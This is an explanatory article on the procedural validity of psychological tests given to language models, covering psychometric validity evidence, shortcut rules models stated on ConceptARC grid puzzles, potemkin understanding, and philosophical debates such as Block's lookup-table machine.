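# Procedural validity of psychological tests for language models: whether correct answers come from reasoning or from shortcuts

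## What a test score claims and what procedural validity adds

Procedural validity is the degree to which the internal process that produces a response to a test matches the ability or trait that the test targets. The concept comes from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental attributes. It has become pressing since researchers began giving human psychological tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of these models now match or beat people on tests of abstract reasoning. High scores alone don't show that the models reason, because a test-taker can often reach the right answer in a way the test's designers didn't intend.

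### From a score to an ability

A psychological test is a set of questions or tasks, called items, and the answers are a sample of behaviour that a tester can score. The tester usually wants to use this behaviour to measure an ability or trait, called the *construct*. For example, a tester might ask a child to continue the series 2, 4, 8, 16 and treat the answer as a sign of how well the child reasons. Anxiety and extraversion are also constructs, but tests of them have no right answers and record what a person typically does. Tests of cognitive constructs, such as reasoning or memory, have right and wrong answers, and a higher score represents more of the ability.

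No one can observe a construct directly, so every score rests on an inference, which can be wrong even when the answers are marked correctly. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of its construct. Three American organisations jointly publish the standard reference work, *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014 edition): AERA (the American Educational Research Association), APA (the American Psychological Association) and NCME (the National Council on Measurement in Education). The book ties validity to a particular interpretation of a score and rejects calling a test valid without specifying that interpretation.

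*Current Concepts in Validity and Reliability for Psychometric Instruments* gives the example of a cardiology board examination. Scores on the exam should accurately reflect what a doctor knows about cardiology, but no one would expect them to measure knowledge of lung medicine or skill at coronary angiography, the X-ray imaging of the heart's arteries. These are different claims about scores from the same questions, and each claim needs its own evidence.

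AERA, APA and NCME sort that evidence into five sources. For a test of schoolchildren's mathematical reasoning, evidence from *test content* shows whether the items cover the kinds of problem that mathematical reasoning includes. Evidence from *internal structure* shows how answers to different items correlate. If the test measures a single ability, children who do well on one half should tend to do well on the other. *Relations to other variables* are correlations with outside measures. Scores should correlate strongly with later marks in mathematics and less strongly with reading speed. The *consequences* of testing count when they result from a fault in the measurement, for instance when wordy problems put children who are still learning English in the wrong class. The fifth source is *response processes*, meaning what test-takers do between reading an item and answering it. All five contribute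 to a single judgement about the interpretation, and the three bodies avoid speaking of separate kinds of validity.

Their example of response processes is close to the difficulty with language models. If a test is meant to measure mathematical reasoning, testers have to find out whether people are reasoning about the material or following a standard algorithm that works only on those particular items. They add that some problems can be solved in several ways, and that sometimes the construct covers only whether a person can solve them, in which case the method doesn't affect what the score means. Evidence about process is needed when the claim is about process, such as when someone reads a score as a sign of reasoning.

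### How psychologists study the process in people

The obvious way to find out how people reach their answers is to ask them. In a think-aloud protocol, a person voices their thoughts while working on an item. In a cognitive interview, the person usually finishes the test first, and an interviewer then goes back over it with prompts such as "How did you arrive at that answer?" Padilla and Benítez (2014), in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, describe a study of this kind in which researchers listened to children filling in a questionnaire on satisfaction with life. Most of the children either checked whether something important to them was present or absent, or made a comparison, so the same rating could come from two different judgements. Individual interviews take time, but *Gathering Response Process Data for a Problem Solving Measure through Whole Class Think Alouds* reports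 that whole-class sessions with third-grade pupils worked at least as well as sessions with one child.

Other methods, among which Padilla and Benítez include eye movements and response times, are indirect and need an extra step of inference. The developers of a test for adult learners in Massachusetts used response times to rule out the possibility that its scores reflected examinees guessing without reading the items, not taking the test seriously, or running out of time. They could not have ruled these out from the scores alone, since a lucky guess and a considered answer earn the same mark.

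Errors can also show which procedure someone used. Suppose a pupil answers 45 to 62 − 27, where the correct answer is 35. The pupil most likely subtracted the smaller digit from the larger in each column, 2 from 7 and then 2 from 6. The same pupil will get 68 − 27 right, because the faulty procedure and the correct one give the same answer there. The pupil would therefore get full marks on a subtraction worksheet that never required borrowing.

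Testers rarely collect evidence of how people arrive at their answers. Padilla and Benítez cite a review in which only 1.8% of validity papers examined participants' response processes. Their own search found 63 papers from 1999 onwards, the year the *Standards* first listed response processes as a separate source of validity evidence. This omission is often tolerable with human test-takers, because test designers have the same kind of mind and long experience of how people go wrong, which gives them some basis for guessing how someone will tackle an item.

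### The same question about language models

That support is missing when the test-taker is a language model. A language model is a large neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, *x*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub>, the network computes a probability for each token that might come next, *P*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub>). The software selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Developers first train the network to predict the next token on an enormous body of text, then train it further to follow instructions. A *reasoning model* has also been trained to write out intermediate steps, called its *chain of thought*, before it answers. To test a model, researchers type the item into its prompt and score the response. Training pushes the network towards good output but leaves largely open which internal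 computation produces it.

In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of research that treats these models as test subjects, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) define procedural validity as the extent to which the internal processes behind a response align with the construct being tested. They introduce it to question what they call the functionalist assumption that correct answers imply the underlying ability. A model might instead have used a *shortcut*, a rule that gives correct answers on the given items using a feature other than the one the test targets. The review places procedural validity under construct validity, alongside the separate problem of whether a construct such as personality means the same thing in a model as in a person.

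This mostly falls under what the *Standards* call response processes. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, an article for the *Annual Review of Psychology*, Lin (2027) defines response process evidence for language models in nearly the same terms, as evidence that the mechanisms generating the outputs align with the processes the intended interpretation assumes. But procedural validity is the match itself, while response process evidence is what a researcher would have to collect to show that the match exists.

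Lin also explains why decades of validation work on people do not carry over to language models. A score could mean something different when the respondent changes, so plausible answers from a model are not enough to show that a scale is still valid. The article draws on a strict account of validity by the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues, which requires that the test-taker have the attribute and that changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. A shortcut breaks the second condition even if the first holds, because a model that answers from a surface feature of the items would get the same score however much or little reasoning ability it had.

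Procedural validity matters for predicting how a model will do on problems unlike those in a test, because that depends on which process produced its test answers. Ye and colleagues define a construct in a language model as a systematic pattern of responses, with no claim about an underlying psychological state. This definition is adequate for describing how a chatbot tends to behave, but much less useful for this kind of prediction. It is close to the view that a machine's answers are all there is to measure. Taken strictly, it would leave little reason to assess procedural validity, because a reliable run of correct answers would already be the construct.

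Researchers have been slow to apply these distinctions. *Is Machine Psychology here?* (Löhn, Kiehne and colleagues, 2024) proposed seven requirements for giving human psychological tests to language models and checked 25 recent studies against them. It found a lack of appropriate methods for assessing construct validity and an unknown amount of influence from test material in the models' training data.

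In psychiatry, "procedural validity" has an older meaning: the agreement between different procedures for reaching a diagnosis when all of them apply the same criteria. *Spurious precision*, an article in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, reports a typical study of this agreement. Independent raters assessed 50 consecutively admitted patients at a centre for first episodes of psychosis, using three diagnostic instruments and the consensus of a team of expert clinicians. All four procedures applied the definitions in DSM-III-R, the American psychiatric manual of the time. Depending on the pair compared, two procedures gave the same diagnosis for only 66% to 76% of the patients. The newer sense of the term concerns the process behind the results, out of worry that two test-takers can give all the same answers but reach them in different ways.

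### Performance, competence and the middle colour

Cognitive scientists distinguish *performance* from *competence*. Performance is observed behaviour on a test, usually accuracy, and competence is the underlying general ability that testers take the performance to show. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) apply this distinction to language models in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They stress that a solver may score well without the competence, or may have the right idea but get the answer wrong by making a mistake in carrying it out.

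The test material is a family of grid puzzles that began with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each ARC puzzle gives a few worked examples, which show a grid of coloured cells before and after some transformation. The solver must infer the rule, apply it to a new grid and produce the result. Grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30, with ten possible colours. Chollet intended the puzzles to need only basic knowledge that people have from early childhood, such as the notion of an object, small numbers and simple geometry.

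A correct grid is weaker evidence of understanding than it looks, because someone who solves one puzzle about counting may have used another strategy that happens to work on that puzzle, as Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) point out in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*. They therefore built ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles around 16 concepts, such as inside and outside, or same and different. Each concept has ten tasks with three test grids each, for a total of 480 grids. They reason that a solver who succeeds across many different uses of a concept probably understands it.

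In one ConceptARC task, the input is a line of coloured cells and the correct output is a single cell with the colour from the middle of the line. People see the puzzle as a picture, and one participant described the rule as choosing the colour in the middle. Language models usually receive the grids as text, with an arbitrary digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. Beger and colleagues gave the text version to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and asked for its rule along with its answer. The model's rule was roughly to find the values that occur least often, sort them by number, and return the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. This rule doesn't mention the middle, but it fits all the worked examples and gave the correct output for the test grid.

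Three rows of digits, made up here for illustration, show how the two rules can agree and where they part.

| Row of colour codes | Colour in the middle | Result of Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 3 5 8 8 | 5 | 5 (the only value that occurs once) |
| 2 5 7 | 5 | 5 (all three tie, and 5 is the second smallest) |
| 5 2 7 | 2 | 5 (the same tie, with the same outcome) |

The second and third rows hold the same colours in a different order. The person's rule depends only on position. Claude's rule doesn't use position and depends instead on the numerical order of the colour labels, which has no meaning in the puzzle. Swapping the labels of two colours could therefore change the rule's answer without changing the picture.

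Under the same conditions, OpenAI's o3 stated the intended rule, to return the middle element of the list, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stated one much like Claude's, so the contrast is not simply between people and machines. These are single responses, and a model may state a different rule on another run. Beger and colleagues do not call Claude's rule wrong, since it does describe the examples. The person saw colours and had no digits to sort. The usual scoring for such puzzles compares only the output grid with the answer key, so the person, o3, Gemini and Claude all get the same mark on this item.

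## How shortcuts produce correct answers

### Why a few examples fit many rules

Claude's rule for the middle-colour puzzle earned a mark because the worked examples didn't exclude it. The same can happen in any puzzle where the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, meaning that the evidence fits more than one hypothesis. Suppose the puzzle used only rows of three cells, with ten possible colours for each cell. There would be 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible rows, and a rule would assign one of ten colours to each row, so there would be 10<sup>1000</sup> possible rules. Three worked examples fix the output for three rows, which leaves 10<sup>997</sup> rules that fit. A correct answer on one test row excludes nine tenths of those, leaving 10<sup>996</sup>.

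Almost all of these rules are arbitrary lists that no one would think of. Solvers can make progress only because they prefer some kinds of rule to others. ARC assumes a preference for describing the examples with simple combinations of its basic notions rather than complicated ones. But the examples don't guarantee that a solver shares this preference, and a solver with different preferences may settle on a different rule. A test item *x* separates the intended rule *r* from another rule *r*′ only if *r*(*x*) ≠ *r*′(*x*). Extra items help only if some of them meet this condition.

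Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped many cases of this kind under the name "shortcut learning". Machine learning researchers already called it dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Psychologists who study animals call it unintended cue learning. In one of the paper's examples, an anecdote passed on by word of mouth, rats seemed to tell apart the colours of a maze's walls but were smelling the paint.

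The paper also describes a small demonstration in which a simple network was trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons, which were smaller, at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore use at least three rules, based on shape, the number of white pixels, or location. New pictures made in the same way could not show which rule it had learned, because all three gave the right answer. When the shapes appeared in other positions, accuracy dropped to chance, so the network had been using location.

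Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on test items from the same source as the training data but fails on items that differ systematically. The star-and-moon network learned its one rule during training, but a language model solving puzzles like those in ConceptARC has to find a new rule for each puzzle from the few examples in its prompt. It may therefore use the intended rule on one puzzle and a shortcut on the next.

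### Six kinds of shortcut in grid puzzles

Beger and colleagues call a rule "correct-unintended" if it fits all the worked examples without using the intended concept. A minority of the models' correct answers came from such rules. The paper describes six common kinds, which overlap and do not cover every case.

Some rules do arithmetic on the colour codes, as Claude's did in the middle-colour puzzle. In a puzzle about above and below, o3's rule was to find each cell with the highest colour number and spread that colour upwards over the other colour in the same column. The intended rule depends on noticing which colour is out of place, and that colour happened to have the higher number in both worked examples. If the two numbers had been swapped, o3's rule would have started from the wrong colour.

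Other rules replace a spatial concept with a check on neighbouring cells. For a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule turned a magenta cell black if it touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. This is fairly close to the concept, since a path to the edge is a reasonable definition of being outside, but the rule is applied to each cell separately rather than to whole shapes. In a solid three-by-three magenta block, the centre cell touches only magenta, so applying the rule once would leave it unchanged even if the whole block were outside.

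A third kind is an elaborate algorithm for something simple. In one puzzle, the answer is a single copy of a repeating pattern. o3's rule was to treat the most common colour as background, delete it from every row, find the shortest stretch that repeats within each row, trim the rows to that length, and then do much the same from top to bottom. The word "shortcut" doesn't fit this rule well. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks learn shortcuts because they are easier to learn than the intended solution, but o3's rule is much longer than the intended one. Beger and colleagues suspect that models use such rules when simpler patterns have failed.

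In a puzzle about stacked shapes, Claude's rule for finding the bottom shape used a proxy, a feature that happens to go along with the right answer. The rule chose the colour with the lowest density, which is the number of cells of that colour divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. This often works because the upper shapes hide part of the lower ones. For example, a four-by-four square with four cells hidden at one corner has a density of 12/16, or 0.75, while a solid rectangle on top of it has a density of 1. But a plus sign made of five cells has a density of 5/9, about 0.56, even when it lies on top, so the rule would choose the wrong shape. Beger and colleagues note that the rule also gives the correct answer on the puzzle's other test grids.

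Models also produce rules with a separate case for each worked example. In a puzzle about completing a shape, a grey template shows what the finished shape should look like. o3's rule deleted the most frequent colour, which happened to be grey each time, and set the final shape according to how many coloured cells each example contained, without using the template as a guide. Such a rule may still give the right output for a new grid, but only by coincidence.

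In the last kind, the puzzle has so few plausible outputs that a solver can do well without the concept. One puzzle about horizontal and vertical seems to allow only two answers, a cyan line along the top or down the right-hand side. The orientation of the coloured shapes determines which is correct, but o3's rule checked whether the grid already contained a cyan cell. A rule like that will be right about half the time.

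### Shortcuts in other kinds of test

Logic questions in words can also be answered by shortcuts. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested models on lists of people standing in a line. The model reads sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob", one for each pair of neighbours and in random order, and then has to say whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. A solver who knows that the question always concerns the two ends can answer from one sentence instead of linking them all into a chain, even in a line of 1,024 people. If Amy is at one end and is in front of Bob, she is in front of everyone. Jiang and Zhai point this out and do not treat success as proof of reasoning in several steps.

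Their results also show how a tendency to answer "yes" can affect a score. When the sentences used "left" and "right", GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the questions, although "yes" was correct for exactly half, and its accuracy was 70.9%. If nearly all its replies were a clear yes or no, these figures imply that it was right about 99% of the time when the correct answer was "yes" and only about 43% when it was "no". The same model would have scored almost perfectly on a test where the correct answers were mostly "yes".

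A model can answer some multiple-choice questions correctly because it favours options in a certain position. *DivLogicEval* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counters this by moving the four options round one place at a time and giving credit only if the model chooses the right one in all four arrangements. A model that always chose the first option would score 25% under ordinary marking and zero under this method. GPT-3.5 scored 57.3% on ReClor, a well-known set of logic questions, with the options in their original order, but only 32.1% under the stricter marking. On about a quarter of the questions, it chose the right answer in the original order but a wrong one in at least one other arrangement. Some of these errors probably come from random variation between runs rather than a preference for a position.

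The same researchers asked GPT-3.5 to answer as well as it could "without performing any logical reasoning". Its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 59.8% on ReClor and from 51.9% to 53.2% on a similar set, LogiQA2. These gains are small, and the standard error of each ReClor score, based on 1,000 questions, is about 1.6 percentage points. The model may also have reasoned despite the instruction, and GPT-3.5 is several generations old. Still, it is odd that the model scored no lower on tests of logical reasoning when told not to reason logically. Chung and colleagues conclude that other kinds of reasoning and knowledge from training contribute substantially to scores on both sets.

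They built their own benchmark, DivLogicEval, to make that kind of help less useful. It joins unrelated everyday sentences into logical arguments, so the answer that sounds most plausible isn't especially likely to be correct. On this benchmark, the same instruction lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 32.2% to 28.6%. A drop is what one would expect if the questions require logic, but guessing among the four options would give 25%, so accuracy had little room to fall.

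A model may also recall answers to test items it saw during training. Discover Magazine's *How Leaky Datasets Undermine AI Math Reasoning Claims* reports that researchers wrote a new set of maths problems, GSM1k, to compare with a published one. Accuracy was up to 13% lower on the new set, and some Mistral and Phi models were among the most affected. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini showed little or no drop. The researchers could not say whether those systems were better at mathematics or their developers had been more careful to keep test items out of the training data.

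### When accuracy overstates or understates competence

A simple formula shows what all these routes do to a score. Let *c* be the share of items on which a solver finds the intended rule, and let *a* be the proportion of those items on which it then applies the rule correctly. On the remaining items, a share of 1 − *c*, the solver uses a shortcut, a guess, a memory or a mistaken rule. Let *s* be the proportion of those that it nevertheless gets right. Adding the two groups gives

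accuracy = *c*·*a* + (1 − *c*)·*s*.

If a solver finds the intended rule and applies it correctly on half the items, and answers the other half correctly 50% of the time, its accuracy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. This is 25 percentage points higher than the share of items it solved using the intended rule.

Subtracting *c* from both sides gives the size of the error when accuracy stands in for competence:

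accuracy − *c* = (1 − *c*)·*s* − *c*·(1 − *a*).

The first term on the right counts items the solver answers correctly without finding the intended rule, and the second counts items it gets wrong despite finding the rule. Accuracy overstates competence when the first term is larger and understates it when the second is larger. The table shows four solvers that all find the intended rule on half the items.

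| *c* | *a* | *s* | Accuracy | Compared with *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 50% | Equal |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% | Too high |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 20% | Too low |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 50% | Equal, because the two errors cancel |

Accuracy alone can't show which case applies, because it is a single number that depends on three unknowns. A score of 75% could also come from a solver that understood three quarters of the items and failed the rest, or from one that understood none of them and used shortcuts that worked three times out of four.

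The value of *a* can be low. When Beger and colleagues presented ConceptARC as images and allowed the models to run Python code, Gemini stated the intended rule on 23.5% of the items but produced only 5.8% of the grids correctly. Even if all of those correct grids came from an intended rule, *a* was at most 5.8/23.5, or about 0.25. For o3 the figures were 40.0% and 29.2%, so its *a* was at most 0.73. The values were low partly because the models misread the images, for example by getting the grid size wrong. These estimates assume that a model that states the intended rule has found it.

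Testers can reduce the effect of luck by requiring several correct answers for one mark. If a solver without the intended rule has an independent 50% chance on each of three grids, it will get all three right only one time in eight. The solver with 75% accuracy in the table would then pass about 56% of the three-grid tasks, much closer to the 50% it solves with the intended rule. This only helps if the shortcut sometimes fails, so it would not detect Claude's density rule, which works on every test grid for its puzzle.

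### Why a short test works for people

Teachers often draw conclusions from short tests, usually with good reason. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that these tests work because people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways. For example, someone who thinks the three lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku they write, so a question or two is enough to expose it.

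The paper defines this formally. Let *X* be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of it. An *interpretation* is a function *f*: *X* → {0, 1} that labels each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct, and *F*<sub>h</sub> is the set of interpretations that people can have. A *keystone* is a minimal set of strings that distinguishes *f*\* from every incorrect interpretation in *F*<sub>h</sub>, so any interpretation in *F*<sub>h</sub> that agrees with *f*\* on all of these strings must be *f*\*.

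Suppose people misunderstood haiku in only two ways: some expected 5, 8 and 5 syllables, and others accepted any poem of three lines. A single 5-8-5 poem would then be a keystone, because both groups would accept it and only someone who understood haiku correctly would reject it. But a model that accepts any poem that mentions a season would also reject the 5-8-5 poem if it didn't mention one. The model would pass the test, yet it would wrongly reject a valid haiku that doesn't mention a season, such as one about a train.

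Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend. A model has it if its interpretation agrees with the correct one, *f*\*, on a keystone but differs somewhere else. They show that human tests carry over to models if the set of interpretations open to models, *F*<sub>l</sub>, is the same as the set open to people, *F*<sub>h</sub>. It would be enough for *F*<sub>l</sub> to contain nothing outside *F*<sub>h</sub>. If models can misunderstand in ways that people don't, a test may contain no item that reveals the misunderstanding.

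To look for such cases, the researchers chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and treated a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define each concept, then judge whether examples fitted it, produce examples that met given conditions, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

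The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The *potemkin rate* is the proportion of further questions a model got wrong on concepts it had defined correctly. Overall, it was 0.40 each for producing and editing examples and 0.55 for judging them. Guessing would get half of the yes-or-no judgements wrong, so the researchers doubled the error rate for judging to make guessing equal 1. The 0.55 therefore means that about 28% of the judgements were wrong.

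*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong forum reply, objects that this doubling makes the results look worse than they are. It halves all three rates, to 0.28, 0.20 and 0.20, although the paper describes the scaling only for tasks where guessing gives 50% and its table mentions it only for judging examples. The 40% rates for producing and editing therefore probably need no correction. A more serious objection is that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a definition is a doubtful keystone even for people. The reply also criticises the lack of a human baseline, though it suggests that people would probably do better than the models. Mancoridis and colleagues did test a stricter keystone, which required some correct judgements of examples as well as the definition, and found that it made later success only modestly more likely. They address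 whether people would make the same errors by giving examples of mistakes that they think someone who understood the concept would not make.

Their definition also counts a model as misunderstanding a concept if it gets a single string wrong, but a person who knows exactly what a haiku is can still miscount syllables. The potemkin rate therefore combines wrong interpretations (a low *c* in the accuracy formula) with failures to apply the right one (a low *a*). GPT-4o's failed rhyme could be either. To study such contradictions, the researchers had models produce an example, or a deliberate non-example, of a concept and then judge it in a separate query. Scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is no better than chance. A model with a consistent but mistaken idea of a concept should agree with its own examples, so GPT-4o's high score suggests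 that a stable misunderstanding, like the 5-8-5 haiku, was often not the cause.

Newer models have trouble with definitions too. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models would notice deliberate errors in definitions, and found 69 faulty definitions that every model accepted. Some of the errors were subtle enough that people might also miss them. One faulty definition left out the condition that a computer loads pages of memory only when a program refers to them. Claude Opus 4.6, running as a reasoning model, included this condition when it described the concept in its chain of thought, but still rated the definition as correct.

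## Whether human-like answers show a human-like process

When a language model does well on a test made for people, the claim that it reasons as they do rests on a short argument:

1. People who pass this test do so by process P.
2. The model passes this test.
3. Therefore, the model uses process P.

The argument is invalid because its premises allow a model to pass the test without using P. It would need the further premise that anything able to pass the test must use P. Mancoridis and colleagues' work on potemkin understanding gives reason to doubt that premise, since a test that detects every human misunderstanding may still miss those of a model.

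### Testing the premises

The first premise, that people answer a test using the process it was designed to measure, may be false, because people take shortcuts too. For example, people's beliefs about a conclusion affect whether they think it follows from the premises. Many accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers", although an argument of the same form would prove that dogs are flowers, since dogs need water too. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) notes that language models also show content effects like this. If a person and a model both accept the argument because they have learned that roses are flowers, they may well share a process other than deduction.

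Whether the second premise is true can depend on whether the model receives the test as text or images. Beger and colleagues tested o3 on ConceptARC at medium reasoning effort without Python tools. It got 77.1% of the grids right when it received them as text, slightly more than people's 73.0%. When it received images, as the people had, it got only 5.6% right.

Most researchers would probably treat the conclusion as likely rather than certain. Bayes' theorem shows what that requires:

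odds of P after a pass = odds of P before × (chance of passing with P ÷ chance of passing without P).

As a made-up example, suppose that 80% of people use process P on a test, and that 90% of them pass, compared with 20% of people who use another method. The odds that a person who passes used P are then (0.8/0.2) × (0.9/0.2) = 18 to 1, or about 95%. With a model, a tester has less reason to expect P and more reason to expect that other methods will work. Suppose the tester gives the model a 30% chance of using P and a 70% chance of passing with another method, and keeps the 90% pass rate for P. The odds after a pass are then (0.3/0.7) × (0.9/0.7) ≈ 0.55 to 1, or about 36%. The pass is still evidence for P, since it raises the probability from 30% to 36%, but it is much weaker evidence than a pass by a person.

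A more detailed match would be harder to achieve without P. For instance, if the same items were difficult for a model and for people, that would be stronger evidence of P than a similar total score. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees* describes the evidence for such a match as uneven. Models can preserve much of the order of difficulty, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests. On a Brazilian national test with 1,031 items, ten models systematically underestimated how hard the items were. Smaller models sometimes match people better than larger ones. Even when the match is close, a model trained on human writing may be reproducing people's mistakes without the process that led to them.

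### Mistaking a match for a mechanism or a mind

Critics use the term *anthropomorphic fallacy* for treating human-like output as sufficient evidence of human-like cognition. *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024) lists six fallacies behind the proposal to replace human research participants with language models, two of which are mistakes of this kind.

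Lin describes two mistakes in interpreting human-like responses. The first, "alignment as explanation", is to conclude that the same mechanism produced a model's responses and human data because the two closely match. Lin gives the analogy of a digital clock and a mechanical clock, which tell the same time by different means. The second, the anthropomorphism fallacy, is to credit a model with beliefs, feelings or intentions because its text is fluent and seems human.

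People can make either mistake without the other. A psychologist might deny that a model has a mind but still conclude from its scores that it solves analogies by the same steps as people. Someone who confides in a chatbot may believe that it cares about them but have no opinion on how it computes its replies. The argument about process P is a case of alignment as explanation, so a tester can reject it without deciding whether models have minds. The published version of Lin's argument, *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, distinguishes functional equivalence (matching outputs) from mechanistic equivalence (matching processes).

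Lin's *Annual Review* article gives an example of misleading human-like answers. In moral dilemmas, GPT models seemed to have human-like preferences, such as saving more lives and putting people before animals. But when researchers relabeled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences reversed.

Some of Lin's claims go further than this evidence. The 2024 paper treats a close correlation with human data as necessary for equivalence, though not sufficient. But a model could use the human process and still score differently because it misread an image, and Lin also accepts in that paper that models can underperform for such reasons. The *Annual Review* article warns of "mechanistic substitution", where next-token prediction produces an answer instead of the psychological process that the test assumes. Its example is a model endorsing the statement "I feel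 anxious in social situations". The objection is strong for anxiety, because the statement reports a feeling, but weaker for reasoning. Next-token prediction is the task that developers train a network to do, and the network might predict the next line of a proof by working it out.

### Block's lookup-table machine

The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of right answers from the wrong process in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against the idea, derived from Alan Turing's imitation game, that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies in conversation. Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour of typing. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and prints the next line. The judge would see an hour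 of intelligent conversation, but Block thought the machine had no more intelligence than a toaster.

No one could build this machine. If the judge could choose from only 1,000 sentences at each turn, there would be 1,000<sup>30</sup> = 10<sup>90</sup> possible sequences of thirty sentences, more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. Block's argument only requires the machine to be conceivable, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If something could behave perfectly and lack intelligence, then intelligence must involve more than behaviour. One objection is that our intuitions about a machine too large for the universe may be unreliable.

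Language models are not machines of this kind, and Lin contrasts them with a program that only searches stored text. But a lookup table for a single test can be small. The answers to all 480 ConceptARC grids would fit in an ordinary computer file, and a program that looked them up would score 100% but could not answer a new grid.

Block concluded that some ways of producing behaviour, such as looking up every reply, are not intelligent, however good the behaviour is. His conclusion still allows an intelligent machine to process information very differently from people.

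### Anthropocentric bias and fair comparison

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf (2026) warn against *anthropocentric bias*, the opposite error to anthropomorphism. It means denying that a system has an ability because it fails for incidental reasons, which they call "auxiliary oversight", or because it succeeds by a non-human process, which they call "mechanistic chauvinism".

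*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) describes a model that failed a test because it would not commit to an answer without high certainty, although its reasoning was intact. Such a failure could lead to auxiliary oversight, the mistake of attributing a failure to a lack of ability when something else caused it. Mechanistic chauvinism is the mistake of denying that a system has an ability because it succeeds by a different process from humans. An ordinary computer adds in binary and most people add in decimal, but this is a poor reason to deny that the computer can add.

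In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone suggested making such comparisons fairer by giving machines human-like limits, giving people machine-like limits, or adapting the task to each. Researchers could try the second approach with ConceptARC, where Beger and colleagues had human results only for pictures, while the models did best with grids of digits. If people who saw only the digits also began to sort them by size, Claude's rule for the middle-colour puzzle would still be a shortcut, but it would look less like a peculiarity of the model.

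Some defend the models more radically by denying that process matters at all. On this view, which its critics call functionalist, having an ability just means succeeding reliably at the tasks that call for it. Functionalism in philosophy of mind is broader. It defines mental states by their causes and effects, including their effects on each other, so a functionalist in that sense can agree with Block about his machine.

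The strength of this defence depends on what "reliably" means. If it means getting the items on the test right, then the program with 480 stored answers can reason abstractly. If it means succeeding on any item of that kind, even one not yet written, then functionalists must also worry about shortcuts, because a shortcut fails on some of those items. They then disagree with their critics only about a process that succeeds on the same range of items as the intended one but works differently.

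That disagreement has no practical effect on many uses of a model. Lin argues that the evidence researchers need depends on how much they claim. A psychologist who uses a model to sort survey comments has to show that it sorts them accurately and consistently. Someone who presents a model as an explanation of human thought has to show that its internal computations are informative about how people think.

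### Three standards for genuine reasoning

People who argue about whether a model "genuinely reasons" may be using different standards. A *human standard* requires the model to use the process that people use. A *construct standard* requires the process specified by the theory of what the test measures. A *generalisation standard* allows any process that works across the whole family of problems.

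A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. A model that accepts the argument about roses because its conclusion is true may meet the human standard, but it fails a construct standard that requires deduction. A program that checks logical arguments by systematically searching for counterexamples may fail the human standard, because it doesn't resemble human thought, but meet the other two.

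Gemini's rule for the ConceptARC puzzle about inside and outside is a harder case. It turned a magenta cell black if the cell touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid.

| Standard | Verdict on Gemini's rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Probably fails | People seem to see a whole shape as inside or outside, while the rule checks cells one at a time. |
| Construct | Depends on the theory | The rule may pass if understanding "outside" means detecting a connection to the edge. It fails if the solver must also recognise whole objects. |
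| Generalisation | Fails as stated | Applied once, the rule leaves the centre of a solid three-by-three block unchanged. |

A small change to Gemini's rule would alter only the last verdict. If the rule repeated the step until nothing changed, it would clear a solid block from the outside in but leave any magenta cells enclosed by another colour. It would then work on many more puzzles, but its process would be no more human-like.

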